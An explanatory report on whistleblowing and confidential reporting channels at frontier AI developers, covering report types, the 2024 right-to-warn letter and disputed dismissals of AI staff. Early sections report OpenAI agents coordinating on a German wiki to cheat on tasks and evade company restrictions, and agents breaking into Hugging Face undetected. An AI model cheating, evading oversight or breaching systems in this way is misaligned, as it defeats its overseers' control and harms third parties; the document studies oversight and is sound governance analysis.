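# Confidential reporting channels for employees and insiders at AI developers

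## What is a confidential reporting channel, and what would AI staff report through it?

A confidential reporting channel lets someone who knows of a problem inside an organisation report it to a person who has a duty to deal with it and will keep the reporter's name private. Banks, hospitals and airlines run such channels, and AI developers have begun to. Using one is a form of whistleblowing, which means telling someone able to act, inside or outside the organisation, about suspected wrongdoing or danger. Whistleblowing includes a private talk with a compliance officer as well as leaking documents. Under guidance from the international standards body ISO, *Whistleblowing management systems* (2021), a whistleblower needs only a reasonable belief, at the time of reporting, that the information is true.

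Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Besides the researchers and engineers on their payroll, they use contractors and vendors' staff, known as the extended workforce, for jobs such as labelling training data. Red-teamers attack models to find weaknesses, and some outside evaluators now work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Anyone in these groups with non-public knowledge of the developer's work is an insider. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) applies to employees, interns, the extended workforce and anyone else who provides services to the company. Legal protection can be much narrower. The whistleblower provisions of SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, apply to employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety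 incidents" (Kwon and Casper, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, 2026).

### What insiders know that others do not

A developer can use a model inside the company long before the public hears of it, or without ever releasing it. Kwon and Casper describe such internal use as quite different from a public launch. Staff often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and an internal AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) may have permission to change experimental code or start training runs. Users complain about a released product, researchers probe it and journalists write about it, but internal use produces none of those signals. SB 53 requires large developers to send state officials a quarterly summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the officials receive no underlying test data and cannot independently check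 what the company tells them.

Outside experts with privileged access see more, and much of it stays private. METR, an evaluation nonprofit, assessed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. It had access to an internal review of the report, some results of internal monitoring and five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version.

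Directors can also lack information that senior managers have. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) treats press accounts of the episode with caution, but cites it as evidence that gaps in knowledge between a board and senior management can have very large consequences.

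Incidents in 2026 showed how long such gaps can last. In May, a swarm of OpenAI agents began using DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers, as a message board to swap ways to cheat on tasks and get around the company's restrictions. Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026) cites two people familiar with the matter who said OpenAI officials knew of this for weeks and kept it quiet. The public learned of it in September, and only because two outside researchers searching for stray agents on the open internet had found more than 15,000 edits. Four people told Reuters that some of OpenAI's investigators had wanted a wider inquiry into such activity and had met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI denies that its lawyers discouraged an investigation. It did admit that its incident reporting needs to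 improve, according to Euronews' *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (2026).

*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a campaigning commentary by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026), describes a similar order of events in July. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and OpenAI disclosed its part only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. But Reuters reported that the agents' plotting had gone undetected for more than a week, and a reporting channel can't help with that because staff can report only what somebody has noticed.

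Most known whistleblowers in other industries were also insiders. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew 30 whistleblowers at random from public lists of notable cases dating from 1978 to 2020. At least 90% worked for the organisation they reported. The lists include only people whose reports got through and became famous, so the figure applies to those who succeeded in exposing a problem and can't be used to estimate how many others saw one and kept quiet.

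### Confidential and anonymous reports

The recipient of a confidential report knows, or can find out, who sent it and promises not to tell anyone, while the recipient of an anonymous report does not know who sent it. People use the two words interchangeably, but the difference matters most when something goes wrong. ISO adds a third category, open reports, whose senders do not ask for secrecy.

Suppose an engineer works on a four-person team that tests how well new models can carry out cyber-attacks. She learns that colleagues elsewhere in the company have been using a new model for a week, although her team hasn't finished testing it.

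If she reports this in confidence, the compliance officer can call her the same afternoon, ask for the test logs and find out what she saw herself and what she heard from others. If her manager drops her from the project a month later, the officer knows she made a report and can ask why. The risk is that the officer, or someone the officer has to tell, could reveal her identity. ISO's definition lets a recipient share the name with those who need to know it, and with others where the law requires.

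If an employee reports anonymously, nobody at the company has a name to leak, though on a team of four her manager may still guess who she is. The officer handling the report can ask her questions only if the channel allows two-way messages, as some web-based hotlines do. Otherwise, the officer may have to drop a vague report that one phone call would have cleared up. She is also less protected from retaliation. If she is removed from her project, she will struggle to show that the company was punishing her for a report that doesn't have her name on it.

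Only 13% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample sought anonymity. As they note, this is weak evidence about demand for anonymity, since anonymous whistleblowers are less likely to become well-known cases.

### Four kinds of report

What the engineer has found could be any of four things, depending on facts she may not have.

If the company has told state officials that the tests were complete, she has reason to suspect a breach of law. A company can also break the law by missing a reporting deadline. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, gives 72 hours. Both shorten the deadline to 24 hours when someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. An employee who knows that an incident has gone unreported therefore has information a regulator would want.

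It could instead be a breach of the company's own safety framework, which is its published set of rules for managing severe risks. The framework sets out which dangers the company tests for and what it will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Fortune (2025), the dangers OpenAI's framework covers range from helping someone make a biological weapon to models that improve themselves and escape human control. If the company's framework requires cyber testing before internal use, the company has broken its own commitment, whether or not it has broken a law. But the company can change its framework, so an employee may report a breach of a rule that no longer applies. Before an update in April 2025, for example, OpenAI had said that it would not release any model that presented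 more than a "medium risk".

Staff may also disagree with a decision about risk when nobody has broken a rule. Perhaps the company's safety framework allows a shortened test, the right executive approved it, and an engineer thinks the executive is wrong about the danger. OpenAI tells staff that if colleagues reached a decision in good faith, on sound reasoning and after real debate, then "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". That seems fair as advice for ordinary work, but it is less reassuring in a field where the gravest dangers may not be covered by any rule. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) says that ordinary whistleblower law did not help the AI company staff who signed an open letter in 2024, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

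The last possibility is a near-miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not, through luck or a late safeguard. Suppose a software fault marked the tests as complete, the model received permission to start training runs, and a technician who happened to be reading the logs shut it off. Everyone followed the procedure and nobody deserves blame, but the company still needs to know because the same fault may exist in other systems. ISO defines wrongdoing as any act or omission that can cause harm, which is broad enough to cover many near-misses, but few technicians would think to report a software fault to a hotline for wrongdoing.

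### Why one channel rarely suits all four

A suspected breach of law needs an investigator who can secure documents, interview people and recommend discipline, and who does not answer to the people under suspicion. If the same investigator also handled near-misses, staff would probably stop reporting them, because they would be inviting an inquiry into a colleague or themselves. Near-miss reports are most useful in large numbers, when an analyst can see that five teams have hit the same fault. Aviation therefore keeps a separate system for them.

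An investigation is also a poor way to handle a disagreement about risk, because there is no culprit and no document will settle whether a model is too dangerous to use. The engineer needs people who understand her argument and can change the decision. Anonymity also serves her less well here, because technical colleagues will want to question her reasoning and may recognise it as hers anyway. A report of a framework breach needs both an investigation to establish what happened and someone with technical knowledge to judge whether the rule required anything different.

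A single channel can serve all staff, who may find one address easier to remember than several. OpenAI takes reports of both misconduct and "AI safety concerns" through one hotline, run by its compliance team, but handles them differently. It responds to misconduct reports with fact-finding, and to safety concerns by reviewing whether the right people are making the decisions and have enough information. OpenAI does not consider this review a formal investigation.

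Under this design, a report's treatment depends on whether it is classed as a safety concern or as misconduct. OpenAI lists failure to comply with the Preparedness Framework among safety concerns, but an intentional violation of its AI safety policies is misconduct. The engineer who sees that the tests are unfinished usually cannot tell whether someone skipped them on purpose, so she cannot tell which category her report belongs in.

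### The stages of a channel

ISO divides the handling of a report into four stages (receiving, assessing, addressing and concluding). Dividing it into six (intake, triage, inquiry, feedback, escalation and learning) makes it easier to see where reports get lost.

At intake, someone receives the report by phone, web form or conversation, records it and confirms receipt to the sender. At triage, someone judges how likely and how severe the harm is, what kind of report it is and who should handle it, and keeps it from anyone it concerns, such as the manager who approved the model without proper checks. ISO includes preliminary measures in triage. For AI, these may matter more than anything that follows, because the company can suspend an untested model that is already running before it establishes the facts. In the inquiry, investigators or technical reviewers find out what happened.

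Feedback means telling the reporter what has come of the report. A reporter who hears nothing cannot correct a misunderstanding or tell a slow inquiry from an abandoned one. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to run an anonymous internal channel for covered employees and to give the reporter monthly updates on the investigation. Escalation moves the matter to someone with more authority or independence when the first recipient cannot or will not act. It works best with a fixed trigger, such as a deadline or a level of severity, because otherwise it depends on the person who is holding up the report. In the learning stage, the company changes a procedure and warns other teams, which is most of the reason for reporting a near-miss.

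### Who can receive a report

The closest recipient for a report is the employee's manager, who knows the work and can often fix the problem the same day, but may also have caused it. A compliance team is further removed from the work and has procedures for protecting names, but it works for the company and may lack the technical knowledge to judge a claim about a model. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* proposes internal auditors, who check management's work on the board's behalf, as another contact inside the company. Employees could also report to the board itself, which can overrule executives.

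A regulator can have legal powers that no office inside the company has, but only over matters within its remit, which excludes many disagreements about risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) mentions a company's board and a designated government body as possible recipients of reports, through secure and perhaps anonymous channels. An independent body, such as a nonprofit that AI companies agree to use, could take reports that fit no regulator's remit, but it would depend on those companies for access to the facts. Journalists can also receive reports and make a problem public, but the press is not strictly a reporting channel because journalists have no duty to solve the problem.

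People tend to raise concerns inside their organisation before going outside it. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, which draws on a journalist's long work with whistleblowers, reports that they usually raise a concern informally, often more than once, and that almost all then try an official channel before turning to the media or legislators. Reports also moved outward in Beri and Baker's cases, where 50% of first reports and more than 80% of last reports went to someone outside the organisation. That 50% is higher than the journalist's account would suggest. Neither source can establish how often people start internally, because both mainly cover people whose cases became public and would miss concerns that a manager resolved early.

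## What did the 2024 right-to-warn letter ask for?

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies to let staff raise safety concerns outside their management. The letter followed a dispute about what people could say after leaving OpenAI.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Technology companies often pay staff partly in equity, a stake in the company that vests in stages. Employees have earned their vested equity and would normally keep it after resigning. OpenAI told departing staff that they would lose theirs unless they signed a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. The agreement had no end date and also forbade them to mention that it existed, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which helps AI insiders find legal support.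 Outsiders therefore could not tell whether a former employee who stayed silent had no complaints or had agreed not to voice them.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on governance and forecast AI progress, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign the exit paperwork. By his account, he had already urged Altman to "pivot to safety", and Altman had agreed but changed little. His vested equity was worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned, according to a New York Times report in the NZ Herald. In a statement reprinted in the blogger Zvi's *OpenAI #8*, Kokotajlo says he had 60 days to sign or lose the equity.

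He confirmed his refusal in an online comment on 11 May, and on 17 May the news site Vox published an investigation into the agreements. According to AIWI, the company contacted him within three hours. Altman apologised the next day, saying that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the clause. Vox then obtained company documents that Altman had signed, which Gizmodo took as a sign that he had known. His signature shows that the most senior people at the company had approved papers containing the threat, though it doesn't prove that he had read the clause.

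On 23 May, OpenAI told former staff that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It also removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from their non-disparagement promises, unless the promise was mutual.

Some emails said that OpenAI was releasing the recipient from the agreement, while others said only that it "does not intend to enforce" it. Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017, was released but had to write back for permission to say so, because he had also promised not to reveal that the agreement existed. As far as Vox reporter Kelsey Piper knew, the only people who had signed after 2019 and received no email were those with mutual agreements.

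Kokotajlo was still not free to describe what he had seen, because OpenAI's retreat did not change the duty of confidentiality that he, like other staff, had accepted when he joined. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI employee who went on to METR, thought confidentiality held back more criticism than non-disparagement did, because it covered anything a person had seen inside the company. She also mentioned informal pressures, such as a company making life harder for a critic's colleagues. Most of the letter is about the duty of confidentiality.

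### The argument and the four principles

Eleven of the signatories came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. The five OpenAI signatories who gave their names had all left the company. The other six, including all four who still worked there, signed anonymously. Kokotajlo said the current employees feared retaliation. Neel Nanda of DeepMind was the only current employee to sign by name. He said he had nothing in particular to warn about and wanted to show that the demand was not aimed only at OpenAI. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

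*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* first points out that AI developers had, at the time, only weak duties to share what they knew about risks with governments and none to share it with the public. The signatories argue that until governments oversee these companies effectively, staff are among the few people who can hold them to account. But confidentiality agreements allow staff to raise a concern only with the company that may be causing it. Whistleblower law was not enough, because many of the risks the signatories feared were not yet illegal.

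Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI employee who signed the letter, described a hypothetical case in which commercial pressure leads OpenAI to give the teams applying its Preparedness Framework too little time to finish their work. An employee who noticed this breach of a public commitment would have nobody to tell except the company.

The signatories asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not use agreements that forbid criticism over risk, or punish critics through their vested equity.
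2. It will provide a "verifiably anonymous process" for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent organisation that has relevant expertise.
3. It will support open criticism and let staff raise concerns with the public as well as with those bodies, provided that they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

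OpenAI had conceded much of the first principle before the letter appeared. But its shares were not publicly traded, so former staff could sell them only when the company arranged a sale. William Saunders, another signatory, pointed out that OpenAI had not said whether it might permanently exclude its critics from those sales.

### What a "verifiably anonymous process" would require

The process in the second principle covers "risk-related concerns", so Hilton's employee could use it without accusing anyone of breaking a law or a company rule. Saunders, in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, defines such a concern as an argument that a system is causing harm or could do so in future. That definition covers all four kinds of report, including disagreements about risk. Former employees can also use the process. They may feel freer to speak, but they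 can no longer reach a hotline that requires a staff login.

The signatories did not define "verifiably", but the natural reading is that employees should be able to check the anonymity before relying on it. A company can sincerely describe a web form as anonymous while its own network records who opened the page, and the employee cannot tell. Checking would take something like an outside operator, a published design that security experts have examined, or access from a personal device. Saunders gives the example of a whistleblower phone line that leads to a single director who can identify the caller. He counts this as a failure because the caller's safety depends on that director's goodwill.

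The three recipients make up for one another's weaknesses. Regulators don't share the directors' interest in sparing the company embarrassment, but in 2024 few regulators had authority over the risks in question or the expertise to assess them. An independent organisation could supply the expertise.

Saunders would send each report to all the recipients at once, which the letter does not specify. In his example, a concern goes to every member of the board, to an official at a regulator such as the Federal Trade Commission if it falls within that regulator's authority, and to a technical specialist at a government body with no regulatory power. No single recipient could then bury the concern, and the company could not decide whether outsiders needed to hear about it. But outsiders would also receive reports based on a misunderstanding before anyone at the company could clear it up.

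He also wants the independent organisation to be credible enough to warn the public without revealing details. For example, it might announce that it had received several confidential concerns about a company and thought the company was behaving irresponsibly on a particular issue. People would have to trust the organisation, because they couldn't see the evidence.

### Which information should go to whom

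Saunders separates trade secrets from the larger body of confidential information. Trade secrets are details of how a system works that would help a competitor copy it. Confidential information is everything the company has not made public, which includes trade secrets but also internal discussions and facts about safety systems that give the company no commercial advantage. He matches each principle to a kind of information:

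| Information | Who may receive it, according to Saunders |
|---|---|
| Public facts, and opinions that reveal nothing confidential | Anyone |
| Confidential information related to a concern, including trade secrets | The board, regulators and an independent organisation, through the anonymous process |
| Confidential information related to a concern, without trade secrets | The same bodies and the public |
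| All confidential information related to a concern | The public, if other processes have failed |

The third row, which covers information that is confidential but not a trade secret, would be the biggest change for staff. If managers said in a meeting that they did not care whether their system made fair decisions, an employee could repeat it in public, because it would not reveal to competitors how the system works. A broad confidentiality agreement would forbid this. The row is hard to reconcile with the fourth principle, under which staff should try the anonymous process first once an adequate one exists. Neither the letter nor Saunders's commentary specifies whether staff should do so before making this kind of information public.

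### Going public as a last resort

Under the fourth principle, staff will use a company's anonymous process first once an adequate one exists. Until then, they "should retain their freedom to report their concerns to the public". A company that wants to keep its problems private therefore has a reason to build a channel that staff will trust and to answer reports, because staff may also go public if the process fails. Going public could also expose trade secrets related to a concern, which Saunders's scheme allows only in this case.

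The signatories did not say who should judge whether a process is adequate or when it has failed. The company will tend to think its channel is good enough, and a frustrated employee will tend to disagree. Saunders suggests a deadline. In his example, company policy allows 30 days to tell an employee how the company will address her concern. She hears nothing in that time, so she speaks to a reporter, revealing as little as possible. A deadline makes it easy to prove that the company did not reply, but it helps less if the company replies in time and refuses to act.

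The incentive has a more basic weakness, which is that the fourth principle is a voluntary promise. A company that declines to make it keeps its confidentiality agreements and its power to dismiss or sue. Only a company that has already accepted the principle, or is bound by a similar law, risks public disclosure by neglecting its reporting channels. Saunders describes the four points as "principles, not laws" that show where laws and company policies should go.

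### Objections to the letter

In a public reply quoted by Zvi, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI agreed that whistleblower protections are necessary. But he thought the letter would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose confidential information whenever they judged it right, which could be dangerous. He would have protected only discussion of risk that revealed nothing confidential. That rule would be easier to apply, but it would not help the employee in Hilton's example, because the shortage of testing time is itself confidential. The signatories had also accepted that staff should avoid unnecessary disclosure and try an adequate channel first. Achiam's worry is more persuasive where no such channel exists, because each employee must then decide alone what the public needs to know.

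Drew reports in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* that OpenAI, Anthropic and others also lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. This objection is weakest when reports go to a regulator or expert body that must keep them secret.

Protecting trade secrets does not keep all dangerous information private. Knowledge of a security flaw may have no commercial value but still help a thief. In September 2024, seven months after leaving OpenAI, Saunders (2024) told a Senate subcommittee in *Written Testimony of William Saunders* that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers at the company could have bypassed access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4. He did not explain how, but if the flaws had still been there, even that general statement might have encouraged an attack. A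 concern of this kind should go first to someone who can get the flaw fixed, which is a good argument for the second principle and a reason for caution about the fourth.

Achiam also predicted that the letter would damage trust inside companies. He said product teams would stop inviting safety staff to sensitive meetings if they expected those staff to block a launch or attack it afterwards. Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that colleagues had sought her views on launches, knowing she might delay them, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Her experience shows that a company can welcome objections raised internally, but it doesn't address Achiam's other concern, which was how colleagues would treat someone who might later go to a journalist.

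Another worry is that staff will present an ordinary disagreement as a danger. Saunders's definition of a concern is so broad that almost any argument about a product could qualify. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the letter was opaque and that the one specific allegation in the accompanying press coverage was in dispute. Kokotajlo had said that in 2022 Microsoft tested a version of Bing in India without approval from a safety board it ran jointly with OpenAI, and that some OpenAI staff believed the product contained the unreleased GPT-4. Microsoft denied that the tests used any OpenAI model. Platformer also acknowledged that confidentiality agreements might explain why the signatories said so little. Newspaper readers had no way to check which model Microsoft was using, but an independent body with access to the records could have done so.

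Zvi supported the first three principles but thought the fourth went too far. He argued that no company could credibly promise not to retaliate over leaked secrets, and that the threat of leaks would do a lot of damage. He believed that a person who sees a grave enough danger should break the rules and accept the consequences, though he thought it reasonable to ask companies not to sue or blacklist such people. His approach keeps frivolous leaks rare, but it relies on individuals being willing to sacrifice their careers, and Kokotajlo's readiness to give up $1.7 million was unusual.

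### How the companies responded

OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial", but she did not commit it to any of the four principles. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported that the company also pointed to its existing anonymous "integrity hotline" and Safety and Security Committee.

Neither OpenAI's hotline nor its committee matched what the signatories had asked for. The hotline opened about two months before the letter, but OpenAI did not post the policy behind it on its website until October 2024, so until then outsiders could not judge how well it protected callers. The committee was only days old and consisted of Altman, three board members and five engineering executives, according to SiliconANGLE's *In public letter, former OpenAI researchers urge increased transparency on AI risks*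 (2024). An employee who brought it a complaint about a senior management decision would have been complaining to some of the people who made that decision.

Google declined to comment to the New York Times. Anthropic was not the target of the letter, but Askell mentioned in her reply to Achiam that the company had an anonymous hotline for concerns about compliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy. In July, after a public discussion of non-disparagement terms in Anthropic's severance agreements, its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had been removing these terms since 1 June and would not enforce those already signed.

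## What has happened to AI staff who raised concerns?

In the week the right-to-warn letter appeared, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner said the company had punished him for taking a security concern to its board. The letter's signatories wanted every employee to be able to raise concerns with the board. In his case and most later ones, the employer gives a different account, and the documents that might settle the matter are private.

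### Leopold Aschenbrenner's security memo

Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. In 2023 he wrote an internal memo arguing that the company's security was "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign spies from stealing its algorithmic secrets or its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he first showed the memo to a few colleagues and senior managers, most of whom found it helpful. A major security incident occurred a few weeks later, and he sent the memo to a couple of board members. By his account, they then pressed management about security, and the human resources department gave him an official warning for sharing the memo with the board.

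OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in the spring of 2024. He says a company lawyer had questioned him about his views on AI progress and security, his conduct during the board crisis of November 2023, and his and his team's loyalty to the company. Investigators searched his files and found that he had shared a brainstorming document about safety with three outside researchers. OpenAI called this a leak. Aschenbrenner says that staff often asked outsiders for feedback and that he had removed a sensitive detail before sharing the document. When he asked what in it was confidential, he says, the company pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work) by 2027 or 2028. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* notes that OpenAI had already published a similar timeline.

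OpenAI denies that Aschenbrenner lost his job because of the memo. A spokesperson said the company appreciated his concerns but "this did not lead to his separation", according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). Aschenbrenner maintains that the company told him the memo did lead to his dismissal. He says he would have received only a warning for the leak if he had not already received one for the memo.

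Both accounts could be true. OpenAI may have dismissed him for the leak, but chosen dismissal over a lighter penalty because he had already been warned. If so, the warning is more troubling than the dismissal for anyone designing a reporting channel, because it would mean that OpenAI had treated a report to its own board as misconduct.

The two sides also disagree about when the security incident happened. Aschenbrenner places it a few weeks after he wrote the memo. OpenAI's spokesperson, quoted by CryptoSlate, said the company had dealt with the incident and told the board about it before Aschenbrenner joined. They may mean different incidents. When Aschenbrenner left, he turned down equity worth close to $1 million because, like Kokotajlo, he would not sign the exit agreement.

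### Shane Jones and Microsoft's image generator

Shane Jones, an engineering lead at Microsoft, reported his concerns to at least nine recipients between December 2023 and March 2024. He had found a way around some of the safeguards on DALL-E 3, an OpenAI image generator that also powered Microsoft's Copilot Designer. On 1 December he told his managers, who sent him to Microsoft's internal system for reporting security incidents. The system's staff closed the case the same day and suggested that he tell OpenAI, because they handled threats to Microsoft's own network and user accounts, according to the message Jones gave to GeekWire. He submitted the details through OpenAI's website on 9 December and says he heard nothing.

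On 14 December Jones posted an open letter on LinkedIn urging OpenAI's board to withdraw DALL-E 3. He told his managers, and his own manager soon told him that Microsoft's legal department had demanded he delete it immediately, with an explanation to follow. Jones deleted the letter but says he never received the explanation, despite asking repeatedly over the next month. At the end of January, after sexual deepfakes of Taylor Swift had spread online, he wrote to members of Congress and Washington State's attorney general. He later met staff of a Senate committee.

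By then he had a second, broader complaint, that Copilot Designer could produce sexualised or violent images from harmless requests. The prompt "car accident", for example, produced a picture of a woman in underwear kneeling in front of a car. He asked Microsoft to withdraw the product until it had better safeguards, or at least to add warnings and raise the app's age rating. A post he wrote for senior leaders on an internal forum received more than 70,000 views. On 6 March he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission and to a committee of Microsoft's board.

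Jones's letter to the committee, *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* (2024), describes a reporting channel in unusual detail from a user's point of view. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI took reports through an email address that forwarded them to five employees. Senders received no tracking number and knew of no deadline for a reply. A senior leader on Copilot Designer told Jones that the office did not forward reports about the product to the people who ran it. If that is correct, the office could receive a report without anyone able to change the product ever seeing it.

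Microsoft said it had "robust internal reporting channels" and had recommended that Jones use them. That seems hard to reconcile with the closed case, since he had used the system his managers pointed him to. Microsoft also said that a senior product leader had passed his feedback to OpenAI. Both companies said they had investigated and found that his technique did not get past their safety filters. That finding addresses only his first complaint. The second did not depend on a technique, and OpenAI had acknowledged in October 2023 that DALL-E 3 sometimes sexualised women in response to innocent prompts.

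After Jones went public, Microsoft began blocking some of the terms that had produced offensive images, including "pro-choice" and "pro-life", GZERO Media reported. Copilot Designer stayed on the market. The Federal Trade Commission acknowledged his letter, but there is no public sign that it did more. Jones kept his job, and OpenAI later thanked him publicly for finding another flaw, according to AIWI's *Shane Jones*. Press attention seems to have brought about in days some of the changes he had been requesting for months, though the Swift images had already put Microsoft under pressure to act.

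### Disputed dismissals at OpenAI and xAI

In early January 2026, OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice-president of product policy. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”* that she had opposed the company's plan for an "adult mode", which would allow sexual content in ChatGPT. Sayidali and colleagues add that she had raised concerns about child safety and lost her job within weeks of objecting. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male employee and that her departure was unrelated to her objections. Beiermeister called the discrimination allegation "absolutely false".

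The timing gives some reason for suspicion, but outsiders cannot establish much more without knowing when the male employee complained, who decided to dismiss her, and whether OpenAI had treated similar complaints in the same way. The company owes the complainant confidentiality and also has its own interest in keeping those records private. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger whistleblower law, argue that when almost nobody can prove retaliation, everyone still at the company learns something from the dismissal. This would happen even if OpenAI's account were entirely true.

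Beiermeister's job also makes her case harder to classify. A head of product policy would normally object to a launch in meetings, as part of her work, rather than through a hotline. Such an objection may leave no dated record that anyone would later recognise as a safety report.

Devin Kim's dispute with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now a subsidiary of SpaceX, also began with ordinary work. Kim joined as an engineer in 2024 and soon rose to a leadership position. In a lawsuit filed in June 2026, he alleges that he repeatedly pressed for safeguards on Grok, the company's chatbot, and that his supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, rejected them although Musk expected proper safety testing. He says Ba abruptly fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present to company leaders on AI safety. If his account is accurate, his concern did not get past Ba, the manager it was about.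 Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that neither xAI nor SpaceX immediately responded to requests for comment, so the details come from Kim alone.

Kim's lawyers argue that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" that the company would commit unlawful acts, from discrimination to spreading weapons of mass destruction. They probably framed the argument this way because an employee who warned of a danger has a stronger claim if the danger was also illegal, a gap in whistleblower law that the right-to-warn signatories had complained about.

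The best-documented dispute of 2026 concerns three OpenAI researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who had all been posting about AI risk. On 10 September, Balesni put the chance that AI would kill all humans at more than 10%. The next day, Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so. Wang replied to the news that a researcher named Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic in protest at the race between companies, and warned about the dangers of rushing towards AI that improves itself. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* (2026) reports that on 1 October OpenAI announced it had "parted ways" with three people, whom the Wall Street Journal identified as Wang, Korbak and Balesni.

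OpenAI said the three researchers it fired had handled sensitive information outside its procedures, including in work with an outside organisation that evaluates models. Korbak says the company told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to a letter the three sent to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and posted publicly, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from anything he shared. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. The company replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

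OpenAI's version has some merit. Many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic were speaking freely about their fears that month, so public criticism alone does not explain why the company chose these three. But OpenAI did not say what information they had shared or which procedure they had broken, so outsiders cannot judge whether the breach was serious. Aschenbrenner had also been dismissed over material he gave to outside researchers. Staff who work with outside evaluators have to share some information to do their jobs, and if the limits are unclear, a company can later find fault with almost any of them.

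The three researchers wrote that how OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had chilled a culture in which staff spoke freely about safety. They are not neutral, but a colleague who works with METR would have good reason to be more careful about what to tell it.

### Sixteen anonymous cases

Most insiders whose concerns reach the public do not give their names. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* summarises sixteen such cases from March 2025 to February 2026. By its own list, seven concern OpenAI, six xAI, two Meta and one Anthropic. In most of them, people took their concerns to the press. Five of the cases show the range:

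| Company and date | What insiders disclosed | Who they were | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safety testing of major models had shrunk from months to days, and some tests used earlier versions than those released | Eight people familiar with the testing | METR supported the account, and Congress took an interest |
| Meta, August 2025 | An internal policy allowed chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children | One employee | Meta revised the policy, and 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies |
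| xAI, September 2025 | Users were asking Grok for child sexual abuse material, and Grok sometimes produced it | More than 30 current and former data annotators | Criminal investigations in France and Malaysia |
| OpenAI, December 2025 | The company had become reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms | Four people familiar with the matter | Wide press coverage |
| xAI, February 2026 | Safety staff had repeatedly warned managers that the company's tools could enable child sexual abuse material | More than six former employees of xAI and its sister company X | French police raided xAI's offices within days |

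The first of these closely resembles Jacob Hilton's hypothetical case of rushed safety testing. The people who noticed it went to the Financial Times.

Some of the other entries are whistleblowing only in a loose sense. One concerns slow progress on a data-centre project, and another concerns subpoenas that OpenAI sent to nonprofit groups, whose leaders complained under their own names. In at least two cases, the main sources were federal employees or a former Pentagon official rather than staff of an AI developer. Some events in the column on what followed may not have resulted from the disclosures. For example, a police raid a few days after a newspaper story may have been in preparation for weeks.

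AIWI observes that these sixteen anonymous disclosures outnumber all the named cases it has documented from nearly a decade. But it has published only six named cases, chosen from a search that found more than 70 named and anonymous cases, and the sixteen are also a selection, so comparing the two totals can't show that anonymous reporting has grown.

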